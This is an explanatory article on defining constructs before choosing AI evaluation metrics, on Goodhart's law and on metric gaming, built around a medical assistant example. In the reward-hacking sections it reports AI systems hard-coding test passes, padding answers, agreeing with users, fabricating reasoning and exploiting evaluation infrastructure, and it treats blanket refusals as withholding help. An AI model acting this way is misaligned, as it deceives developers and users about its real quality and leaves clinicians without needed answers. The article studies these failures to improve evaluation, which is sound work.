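# Defining what an AI evaluation measures before choosing its metrics, and how metric design affects gaming

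## Constructs, metrics and Goodhart's law

An AI evaluation is a procedure for judging what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by scoring a sample of its outputs on a set of tasks. Developers use these judgements to decide which version of a model to release, and customers use them to choose between products. Nobody can directly observe the properties that matter most to these people, such as safety, reasoning ability or faithfulness to evidence, so they have to use the score as a proxy.

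A score may fail to track the intended property at all, a problem psychologists have studied since the 1950s as construct validity. It may also track the property well until people start choosing or training systems to raise the score, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. AI evaluators face both problems. Common advice is to define each property before choosing any metric, and then to give each property its own metric. Whether this makes scores harder to game depends on how metrics fail and on who or what is pushing the score up.

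### From construct to claim

A nurse asks an AI assistant whether a patient with reduced kidney function can take a certain painkiller. The assistant receives the drug's leaflet and a treatment guideline with the question, and writes a short answer with citations. Its developer wants the answers to be grounded, meaning that the documents support what the answers assert. Anyone can check one sentence against one leaflet, but the developer cares about the assistant's general tendency to stay within the documents it is given, including on questions that nobody has asked yet. That tendency is a *construct*, a property that evaluators cannot observe and have to infer from behaviour.

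Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the gap between behaviour and construct with a maze-solving system. The share of mazes solved describes performance on one test, but an evaluator can infer little about the system's underlying ability without knowing how hard the mazes were. Even a poor solver may complete 80% of trivial mazes. Burden treats evaluation as a form of prediction, since people test a system to learn how it will perform in use.

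*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a chain that runs from a phenomenon (its word for the construct) through a task and a metric to a claim. *Operationalisation* means turning the defined construct into tasks and scoring rules that someone can carry out. A *metric* is a rule that turns observed outputs into a number, and it serves as a *proxy* when evaluators use it in place of the construct. The paper uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as its worked example. The table shows GSM8K alongside a possible evaluation of the medical assistant.

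| | Construct | Task | Metric | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Short free-response answers to grade-school word problems | Exact match with the correct answer | The model can reason through mathematics at this level |
| Medical assistant | Grounding | 200 clinical questions, each with a leaflet and a guideline | Score out of 100 from a *judge*, a language model that grades responses | The assistant will stay within its documents when clinicians use it |

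Any one of these links can fail while the others hold. GSM8K's word problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer does not show which skill the model lacked. The benchmark's creators recognised arithmetic as a confounder and gave their own model a calculator. Models have scored markedly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models' training data included the original questions or close variants. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful when people treat the same score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, where the fault lies in the claim rather than in the task or metric.

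### Two ways a metric misses its construct

The vocabulary for these faults comes from psychological testing. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Researchers usually checked a test by correlating it with an outside criterion, such as a psychiatrist's rating of the same patients. But a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity or anxiety may measure the trait no better than the test does. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that when no available criterion is fully adequate, researchers have to defend their interpretation of the score with a whole pattern of evidence.

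Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead be measuring academic ambition. If the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, in this case proneness to anxiety.

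In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick named two major threats to validity. One is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the test leaves out an important part of the construct. Suppose the medical assistant's judge compares each sentence only with the passage it cites. An answer can then quote the standard dose correctly but omit the exception for kidney disease, which appears two lines after the cited passage. The judge gives the answer full marks, although the document as a whole does not support the advice.

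*Construct-irrelevant variance* is the opposite fault, in which the score depends on something outside the construct. It can make a test too hard. If the scoring software accepts only answers in a strict data format, an assistant that grounds its answers well but misplaces a bracket will score badly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills like formatting separately and allowing retries. Other irrelevant features make a test too easy. Messick mentions clues in the format of a question and material that a test-taker already knows. A model trained on the leaflets would have the second advantage.

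Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Clear writing is irrelevant if the construct is grounding, but central if it is usefulness to a nurse. This is a practical reason to define the construct first, since without a definition an evaluator cannot tell whether a judge that favours clear prose is biased or scoring correctly. Both threats also matter for gaming, because a developer can neglect whatever the metric omits without lowering the score, and can raise the score by increasing any irrelevant feature that affects it.

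### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A metric that tracks its construct well today may stop doing so once people make it a target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how several central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had until then kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

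Neither version explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* arises from ordinary error. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for a high *M* selects for lucky noise as well as a high *G*. For example, the developer of the medical assistant might score forty versions and keep the one with the highest score. True grounding varies between versions with a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 70, and luck in the choice of questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. If both are normally distributed, a version that scores 80 has an expected true value of 70 + 10 × 16/25, or about 76. The top scorer is still the best choice available, but its score overstates its expected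 grounding. This effect occurs with every inexact metric. It is usually mild, though *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can turn harmful when very large errors are common enough.

In *extremal Goodhart*, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose the developer checked the judge against human experts on answers with two to six citations, and within that range more citations went with better grounding. A new version of the assistant then produces thirty citations per answer, but the documents don't contain thirty relevant passages. Most of the citations point to irrelevant text, yet the judge's marks keep rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because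 behaviour changes sharply.

*Causal Goodhart* requires someone to intervene. Suppose the assistant's longer answers have tended to be better grounded because it wrote more when the documents covered the question fully. Good coverage caused both the length and the grounding. The developer now instructs the assistant to write longer answers. Coverage stays the same, so the documents don't support the extra sentences, but a judge that has learned to associate length with quality gives the longer answers higher scores. The original correlation was real and would have remained useful for choosing among existing answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses answer length to illustrate the causal form.

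*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs only when a second party has its own goals. A hospital announces that it will buy whichever assistant gets the highest grounding score. One vendor discovers that the judge gives higher scores to sentences beginning "According to the guideline", and adds those words to every answer. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this, where the incentive itself produces the behaviour, cobra effects, after the supposedly historical bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

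The second party may also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial effects aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a metric, but it warned that later models might do so. Models are no longer too weak to do this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a report by the evaluation organisation METR on frontier models that exploited the evaluation infrastructure, or test cases they could see, instead of completing the task.

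Ulurmak and Kurban urge caution in using the four forms as diagnoses. A symptom alone, such as a score that rises while independent checks stay flat, does not identify its mechanism, and the right remedy depends on the mechanism. If the developer with forty versions was merely lucky, retesting the winning version on fresh questions will reveal this. If the judge overrates long answers, fresh questions will not help, because the judge will overrate the new answers too. The developer then needs a *held-out measure*, one not used in training or selection, such as a review by pharmacists.

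### Where the pressure comes from

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people or algorithms select or train systems for a high score. *Gaming* is raising a score without a matching rise in the construct, whether a developer does it deliberately or it results unintentionally from training. Optimisation pressure comes from three sources, which can affect a metric in different ways.

Choosing among finished models puts the least pressure on a metric. Because it doesn't change the models, it can produce regressional and extremal effects but not causal ones. The pressure grows with the number of candidates, and it can also build up across a research field. Bean and colleagues note that when many groups try to improve on one popular benchmark, the methods that survive are those suited to that benchmark, even if every group acts in good faith.

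Training on the metric is stronger because it changes the model itself. Thomas and Uminsky observe that training a neural network means adjusting it to improve a numerical measure, so the measure is a target by definition. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one such algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

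Suppose the medical assistant writes four answers to the nurse's question, and the judge gives them 90, 60, 60 and 30. The basic formula in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the average score, 60, from each, giving advantages of +30, 0, 0 and −30. (Implementations commonly also divide by the spread of the group's scores.) The update pushes the model towards whatever set the first answer apart. If that was closer reading of the leaflet, grounding improves, but if it was more citations, the assistant learns to cite more. The algorithm receives only the scores, so it treats both cases the same way, and training repeats the comparison over many prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard version also penalises drift from a reference model. This penalty restrains the process but does not correct the judge.

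*Reward hacking* is gaming that arises when a model trains on a metric as its reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as reaching a high proxy reward without satisfying the true objective. In an old example, repeated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras. Language models have written hard-coded solutions that pass a programmer's tests without solving the general problem. Other forms, covered in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), include padding answers, agreeing with the user and fabricating reasoning.

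People can manipulate a metric deliberately, without any training algorithm. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals in the 2000s responded to emergency department waiting-time targets. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% reported being seen that quickly. The survey could serve as a held-out measure because the hospitals' targets did not depend on it. The gap of 21 percentage points gives a rough idea of how much the official figure overstated the share of patients seen within four hours.

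## How to define a construct before choosing a metric

The patient survey could expose the English hospitals' figures because patients and officials meant much the same thing by "seen within four hours." People who ask whether a medical assistant is safe may agree far less about what "safe" means. A pharmacist may be thinking of wrong doses, a hospital lawyer of leaked records, and the developer's security team of users who want to poison someone. A developer that uses a ready-made "safety" benchmark accepts someone else's choice among these meanings, often without finding out what it was.

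*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for making that choice openly, adapted from Adcock and Collier's 2001 framework for social scientists who measure abstract and disputed concepts. The procedure has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Evaluators define the concept at the first two levels before deciding how to measure it.

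### Four levels, from a word to a number

The *background concept* is everything that people mean by the word. In Wallach and colleagues' running example, text that demeans social groups, the background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. For the medical assistant, "safety" at this level includes harmful recommendations, missing warnings, privacy, deliberate misuse, and refusals that delay treatment. The main decision is whom to ask. If the developer asks only its own engineers, they may not mention refusals, because the nurses are the ones who have to phone the pharmacy when the assistant declines to answer.

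The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition tied to observable things. In the demeaning-text example, evaluators choose groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and then identify linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in an output. The definition also has to state how to combine the indicators, which in this example are added together.

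A first draft for the medical assistant might read, "An answer about medicines for an adult inpatient is safe if a nurse could act on it without harming the patient. Privacy and deliberate misuse are out of scope. An answer is unsafe if it recommends a drug or dose that the patient's condition rules out, omits a warning that would change the decision, fails to advise urgent help when the symptoms require it, or withholds information the nurse needs."

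This draft covers drugs that the patient's condition rules out, but not drugs that interact badly with something the patient already takes. A pharmacist would probably notice this omission in half a page of plain English, but would be much less likely to notice it in a judge's prompt and a few hundred lines of scoring code. This is one of Wallach and colleagues' main reasons for writing the definition down separately. The draft's rule for combining indicators needs the same scrutiny, because it treats a lethal overdose and an unhelpful refusal alike.

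The *measurement instruments* are the procedures and tools that produce the numbers, including annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers as possible annotators. These annotators differ in what they know and how much they cost to hire, but all of them need guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The developer of the medical assistant could hire pharmacists to grade the answers, or give the same guidelines to an automated judge.

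At this level, the typical fault is that the instrument doesn't match the definition. For example, a judge might pass any answer that ends by telling the nurse to consult a doctor, even if it gives the wrong dose. Software bugs can also cause a mismatch. Wallach and colleagues imagine an audit that finds a bug leaving one indicator out of the total. If that were the indicator for withheld information, a version of the assistant that refused half of all questions would look very safe.

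The *measurements* are the numbers evaluators get by applying the instruments to actual outputs. Evaluators must first decide which population of outputs they care about and how to sample from it. Suppose the developer draws 400 questions from one hospital's daytime records, and the pharmacists find 12 unsafe answers, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. It applies only to questions like those in the sample. Night staff may ask about sicker patients, and a children's ward would need a new definition as well as new questions.

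Wallach and colleagues add a step in which evaluators use the results to go back and question both the instruments and the definition. Some of these checks are statistical, while others need only a knowledgeable reader to judge whether the definition looks reasonable.

### Why the order matters

AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models, which define stereotypes only in general terms. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If two workers decided differently, the benchmark contains both answers, and it is hard to tell what its score measures.

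Small technical choices can hide a definition in the same way. Some evaluators measure how much a model regurgitates its training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. They have to decide how long a copied passage must be to count. Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens (words or parts of words) should be enough, or 50, and whether a translation counts as a near-verbatim copy. A programmer can settle these questions without noticing that the answers might matter in court.

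Choosing a metric before defining the construct also makes the metric very hard to refute. Suppose the medical assistant's developer buys a judge that another company sells as a safety scorer, and the judge gives its highest scores to answers full of disclaimers. A critic finds one such answer that also contains a dangerous dose. Without a prior definition, the developer can redefine "safety" to fit whatever the judge rewards, in this case by replying that the word mainly meant appropriate caution. If the developer had first written down that a nurse must be able to act on a safe answer without harming the patient, that answer's high score would count as an error.

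Defining the construct first is especially important for detecting gaming, because nobody can do that without some idea of what a real improvement in the construct would look like. If a developer defines the construct as "whatever the judge measures", every gain in the score counts as a real improvement, so the developer can never detect its own gaming.

Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise a definition as they learn what is feasible and what it costs. The missing drug interactions would be an excellent reason to revise it. A favoured model's bad score would not, but outsiders may be unable to tell which reason prompted a change. It would help to keep a dated record of each change and the reason for it, much as medical researchers register a trial's outcomes before they collect data.

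### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

Even after defining a construct carefully, evaluators still have to work out what claims a score can support. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make. They distinguish claims about a *criterion*, which evaluators can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. High accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system will do well on the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which involves much that Olympiad problems don't test.

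The medical assistant's 3% could serve as evidence for at least three claims.

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% of the assistant's answers to such questions are unsafe, by the written definition | The criterion that the pharmacists measured | The questions cover the relevant medicines and patients, and the result holds wherever the claim is meant to apply |
| Wards that use the assistant will have few medication errors | A different criterion | Test scores predict error rates on wards |
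| The assistant is safe | A construct | The indicators reflect the parts of safety, and the scores agree with other measures of safety but not with measures of something else, such as politeness |

All three claims need the evidence in the first row. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a very similar case. Someone counts a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions, interprets the count as a measure of safety, and then declares the model trustworthy or ready for use. That declaration can be unjustified even when the count is accurate.

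For claims about constructs, Salaudeen and colleagues use Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a *nomological network*, a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. If the pharmacists' test measures safety, versions that score well should need fewer corrections from doctors, and the score should not improve merely because answers get longer. They consider these networks vital and note that AI evaluators still lack explicit ones.

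They also let evaluators work backwards from an existing measurement to whatever narrower claim it can support. This avoids the danger described above, even though it seems to break the rule about order. A developer that retreats from "the assistant is safe" to the claim in the first row has narrowed its claim to fit the evidence. The danger arises when a developer keeps the broad claim and quietly changes what "safe" means.

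### What benchmark builders do in practice

Critics made this complaint before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that well-known benchmarks such as ImageNet (image classification) and GLUE (language understanding) could not support the claims of general ability that people based on them, because any dataset is finite and reflects a particular context. They did not deny that such benchmarks were useful.

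Bean and colleagues later measured how common the problem was. They searched 46,114 papers, none later than 2024, from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found 2,189 that matched their keywords. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would correspond to matching answers about 76% of the time. The study's percentages are therefore a fair guide to broad patterns, but the ones that depend most on judgement could easily be off by several points.

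Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed definition. In total, 61.2% of the papers treated the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4%, but the bar was low. It could include authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

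Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a rival medical assistant gave 16 unsafe answers out of 400, a rate of 4% compared with the first one's 3%. Without an uncertainty interval around each figure, a hospital might mistake that four-answer gap for a real difference in safety.

The review's checklist for defining a phenomenon has three items:

- Give a precise definition that can be put into operation.
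- State what the definition covers, and acknowledge what it leaves out.
- Identify any sub-components, and make sure to measure them separately.

The draft definition of safety partly meets the first two. The third would require the developer to publish all four indicators as well as the total. Suppose a new version gives 2 answers with a wrong dose instead of 8, but withholds needed information in 10 cases instead of 4. The total is still 12, so a hospital that saw only the total would conclude that nothing had changed. Bean and colleagues accept, though, that combining several measures of one concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

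These papers do not show that benchmarks built this way are better. Bean and colleagues recorded what benchmark builders did, but did not test whether well-defined benchmarks predicted real-world performance more accurately or resisted gaming for longer. Wallach and colleagues argue from examples and from the experience of social scientists. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, lists weak construct validity and gaming among the field's systemic flaws. It shows how often researchers report these problems, but not that defining the construct first would have prevented them.

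A direct test of defining first might give two teams the same brief, require only one to write its definition first, and see whose benchmark better predicts how often doctors correct the assistant over the following year. Neither Bean's team nor Wallach's ran such a test, so the case for defining first rests on argument and on surveys of practice. The argument is strong for interpretation, since nobody can check a claim about safety without knowing what it means. It is plausible that defining first also makes scores more predictive, but these works don't demonstrate it.

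### Whether evaluation needs constructs at all

Some of the most successful benchmarks in AI followed no such procedure. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that benchmarks grew out of common sense and intuition in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay the institute published ahead of his 2026 book of the same name. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Even so, ImageNet reliably guided improvements in image classification through nearly a decade of intense competition.

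Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy scores don't, even between similar datasets. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

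One could question whether evaluators need constructs at all. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants wants to know which will do better, and a test that predicts this is useful even if nobody can define what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues report a similar position from the measurement theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen. On that view, if Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, it can be valid for that use even while "mathematical reasoning" remains poorly defined.

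In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they tested the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, ignoring ties. They then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it. Average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After this training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

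These results support the ranking view only under certain conditions. A hospital buys an assistant as it is, and the rankings of models as released often conflicted, even between benchmarks in the same subject. The two mathematics benchmarks, for example, had a tau of just 0.55. The rankings became consistent when they compared how well each model could do after equal preparation. The models were also small by current standards, with no more than 14 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of knowledge, language or reasoning, and none measured safety.

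Hardt's own conclusions are more cautious than those others might draw from his work. He accepts the critics' case, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. He also writes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to multi-task language model benchmarks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview with him, sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

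Sanmi Koyejo, one of Salaudeen's co-authors, replies from the measurement side in *Compass and certificate*. He argues that one camp is defending one use of benchmark scores while the other is attacking a different use. A benchmark can be a compass that shows developers which of two models is better without being a certificate that either is good enough. He cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed.

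Some decisions need only a ranking of models. A developer that follows a misleading ranking usually wastes a training run and can try again. A hospital choosing an assistant also needs to know whether it is safe enough, because an unsafe one would harm patients who had no say in the test. The best of five assistants may still give too many dangerous answers, which a ranking of the five would not reveal. Results produced for one use are also easily put to the other. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that developers now announce benchmark results mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where a member of the public could easily read a comparison between models as a guarantee.

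Koyejo adds that people need reason to trust even a compass, because developers can train for a particular test and so distort the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) supports him by treating progress in computer vision, measured with ImageNet, as one of several inferences that depend on assumptions about construct validity. On that account, people who rely on rankings are using a theory of what the benchmark measures, even if they haven't written it down.

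The evidence from rankings does count against the harshest critics. If a benchmark with a vague definition can still rank models correctly, Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they say that missing evidence of construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

Prediction is harder to rely on for safety, however, because people can disagree about the outcome being predicted. In mathematics, the outcome can be the number of correct answers on another exam, and hardly anyone disputes which answers are correct. For the medical assistant, it might be the number of patients harmed. Someone then has to decide whether a six-hour delay counts as harm, and whether the assistant or the nurse caused it. So a developer that avoids defining safety in the test still has to define it when recording the outcomes.

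### When people disagree about the definition

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) generalize this difficulty in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. Benchmarks let AI researchers bypass old disputes about the nature of intelligence and measure what systems could do. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether a system is safe or aligned depends on criteria that people have to construct through deliberation. Higher benchmark scores went with real progress on earlier questions, but nobody has yet established that they do for safety and alignment.

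People can disagree about what counts as harmless, which can make defining the property first seem hopeless. For example, a nurse treating an overdose might ask the assistant how much paracetamol is toxic. Under one definition, any answer that names the amount is harmful, because another user could misuse it. Under the draft definition above, refusing to tell her is harmful. An answer that names the amount therefore fails under the first definition and passes under the second, and no further facts about the answer would settle which definition is right.

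This kind of disagreement can also arise when people's values don't conflict but their purposes differ. In Branford and Kraft's example, software engineers want to know how accurately a model will calculate in a particular application, while cognitive scientists want to compare its mathematical abilities with human thought. Each group therefore needs its own definition.

Wallach and colleagues argue that an evaluator cannot avoid choosing a definition. A harmlessness metric scores the paracetamol answer as harmful or harmless even if nobody has discussed which it should be. If the evaluator writes the definition down, nurses and patients can object to it. Where there is no consensus, Bean and colleagues recommend at least saying what the term excludes, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". For harmlessness, the evaluator might say that refusing does not by itself make an answer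 harmless.

Consulting more people about a definition gives more of them a say, but whoever writes it still has power over it, because the developer eventually has to decide. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who choose certain social groups to study give the others lower priority.

Several definitions can be defensible without being equally good. Salaudeen and colleagues insist on looking at a wider network of relationships, which helps in judging between them. If doctors most often had to correct advice from the assistants that a test labels safest, almost everyone would call it a poor test of safety, whatever their views on paracetamol.

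When two definitions pass that sort of check, the practical course is to measure both and give them different names. Two benchmarks labelled "harmlessness" can rank the same models in opposite orders without either containing an error, and an average of the two would be very hard to interpret. The developer could instead publish how often the assistant tells anonymous users what doses are toxic and how often it refuses a clinician. A hospital would probably worry more about the second, and a company running a public chatbot about the first.

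## Telling fidelity, grounding, accuracy and safety apart

Giving different properties different names helps only if people use the names consistently, and researchers studying how language models handle facts often don't. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping sets of terms for false or unsupported output, and warns that the lack of standard terms makes it harder to compare error rates. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such studies. The studies differ in their models and tasks, and a hospital comparing two of these figures also can't assume that they count the same kinds of error.

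An answer has *fidelity* if it conveys its source's content without distorting it or leaving out anything important. It is *grounded* if the supplied evidence supports each of its claims, and *accurate* if the claims are true. *Safety* covers both avoiding harm and not refusing legitimate requests.

Evaluators assess both grounding and fidelity by comparing an answer with documents. For grounding, they check whether the documents support what the answer says, and for fidelity, they look for anything important in the documents that the answer lost or changed. Accuracy depends on whether the answer is true, whatever the documents contain, and safety depends on what happens to people who rely on the answer or fail to get one.

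Papers use "faithfulness" to mean several different things. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats full grounding as the highest degree of faithfulness to the supplied context. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, calls an answer unfaithful if it misinterprets the question, while the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) calls it unfaithful if it departs from the user's instructions. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) calls a model's explanation faithful if it matches the model's underlying computation. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for how rarely a judge passes a failed attempt. The meaning of "accurate" varies too. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* labels a response accurate when the supplied document supports it, even if the response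 repeats a mistake in the document.

### Four answers to one question

The nurse's earlier question was about an imaginary painkiller for a patient with reduced kidney function. The guideline permits the drug for such patients, starting at the lowest dose. The leaflet sets a limit of 400 mg a day and warns against ever combining the drug with lithium. But the leaflet dates from 2019, and the regulator has since halved the limit to 200 mg. The nurse hasn't mentioned what else the patient takes.

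| Answer | Fidelity | Grounding | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Yes. Start at the lowest dose, give no more than 400 mg a day, and never combine it with lithium." | Pass | Pass | Fail: the limit is now 200 mg | Fail: the patient could get twice the limit |
| B. The same answer with 200 mg, a figure the model remembers from training | Fail: it changes the leaflet's limit | Fail: neither document supports 200 mg | Pass | Pass |
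| C. "Yes. The guideline permits it for patients like yours. Start at the lowest dose." | Fail: it omits the lithium warning | Pass | Pass, sentence by sentence | Fail: dangerous if the patient takes lithium |
| D. "I can't give advice about medicines." | Fail: it conveys nothing from the documents | Pass: it makes no claim that needs support | Nothing to score | Passes a harm check, but withholds help |

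Each answer needs a different fix. The developer should replace the leaflet that answer A relied on, find a citable source for answer B, add a check for omissions for answer C, and relax the refusal behavior that produced answer D.

Answers like A are a real problem. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) argues that grounding an answer in guidelines can make it defensible rather than accurate. It criticises one answer for relying on 2018 guidelines without hinting that the reasoning in newer sources might differ. It also describes a guideline-directed answer from the medical assistant OpenEvidence that recommended raising a patient's dose of the diuretic furosemide instead of lowering it.

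Whether answer B is a fault depends on what the developer promised. The assistant in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which answers questions about British clinical guidelines, is told to use only the guideline text it receives. Answer B breaks that rule even though it is true, and the nurse cannot check the figure. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* goes further and counts correct statements without proper evidence as a kind of hallucination.

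If the leaflet is outdated, the assistant can still give a grounded and true answer by attributing the limit to it, as in "The 2019 leaflet sets a limit of 400 mg a day, so check whether that is still current." This answer is much safer than answer A, but a grounding metric scores it no higher.

### Grounding: from the answer back to the evidence

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, has 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it and an instruction to answer only from that document. A judge model passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The benchmark score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged across several judge models because models tend to favour their own outputs.

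An evaluator could instead split each answer into claims and report the share that are supported. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten would then score 90%, whereas it fails under the all-or-nothing rule. The all-or-nothing rule suits medicine, where one invented dose can harm a patient, but it favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a five-claim answer passes about 90% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only about 67%.

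The easiest way to score well is therefore to say very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The response calls wind energy renewable and clean but adds that it has "some challenges too." The document supports all of this, but the user learns almost nothing. To prevent this, the judges also decide whether each response adequately addresses the request. Responses that fail this check count as inaccurate. How strict the check is depends on how evaluators combine the judges' votes. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language-model training, describes a version in which one judge's approval is enough.

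The filter should catch answer D and the remark about wind energy. It is less likely to catch answer C, which addresses the nurse's question but leaves out one crucial sentence. A *coverage* score, which checks an answer against a list of essential facts, would catch that omission.

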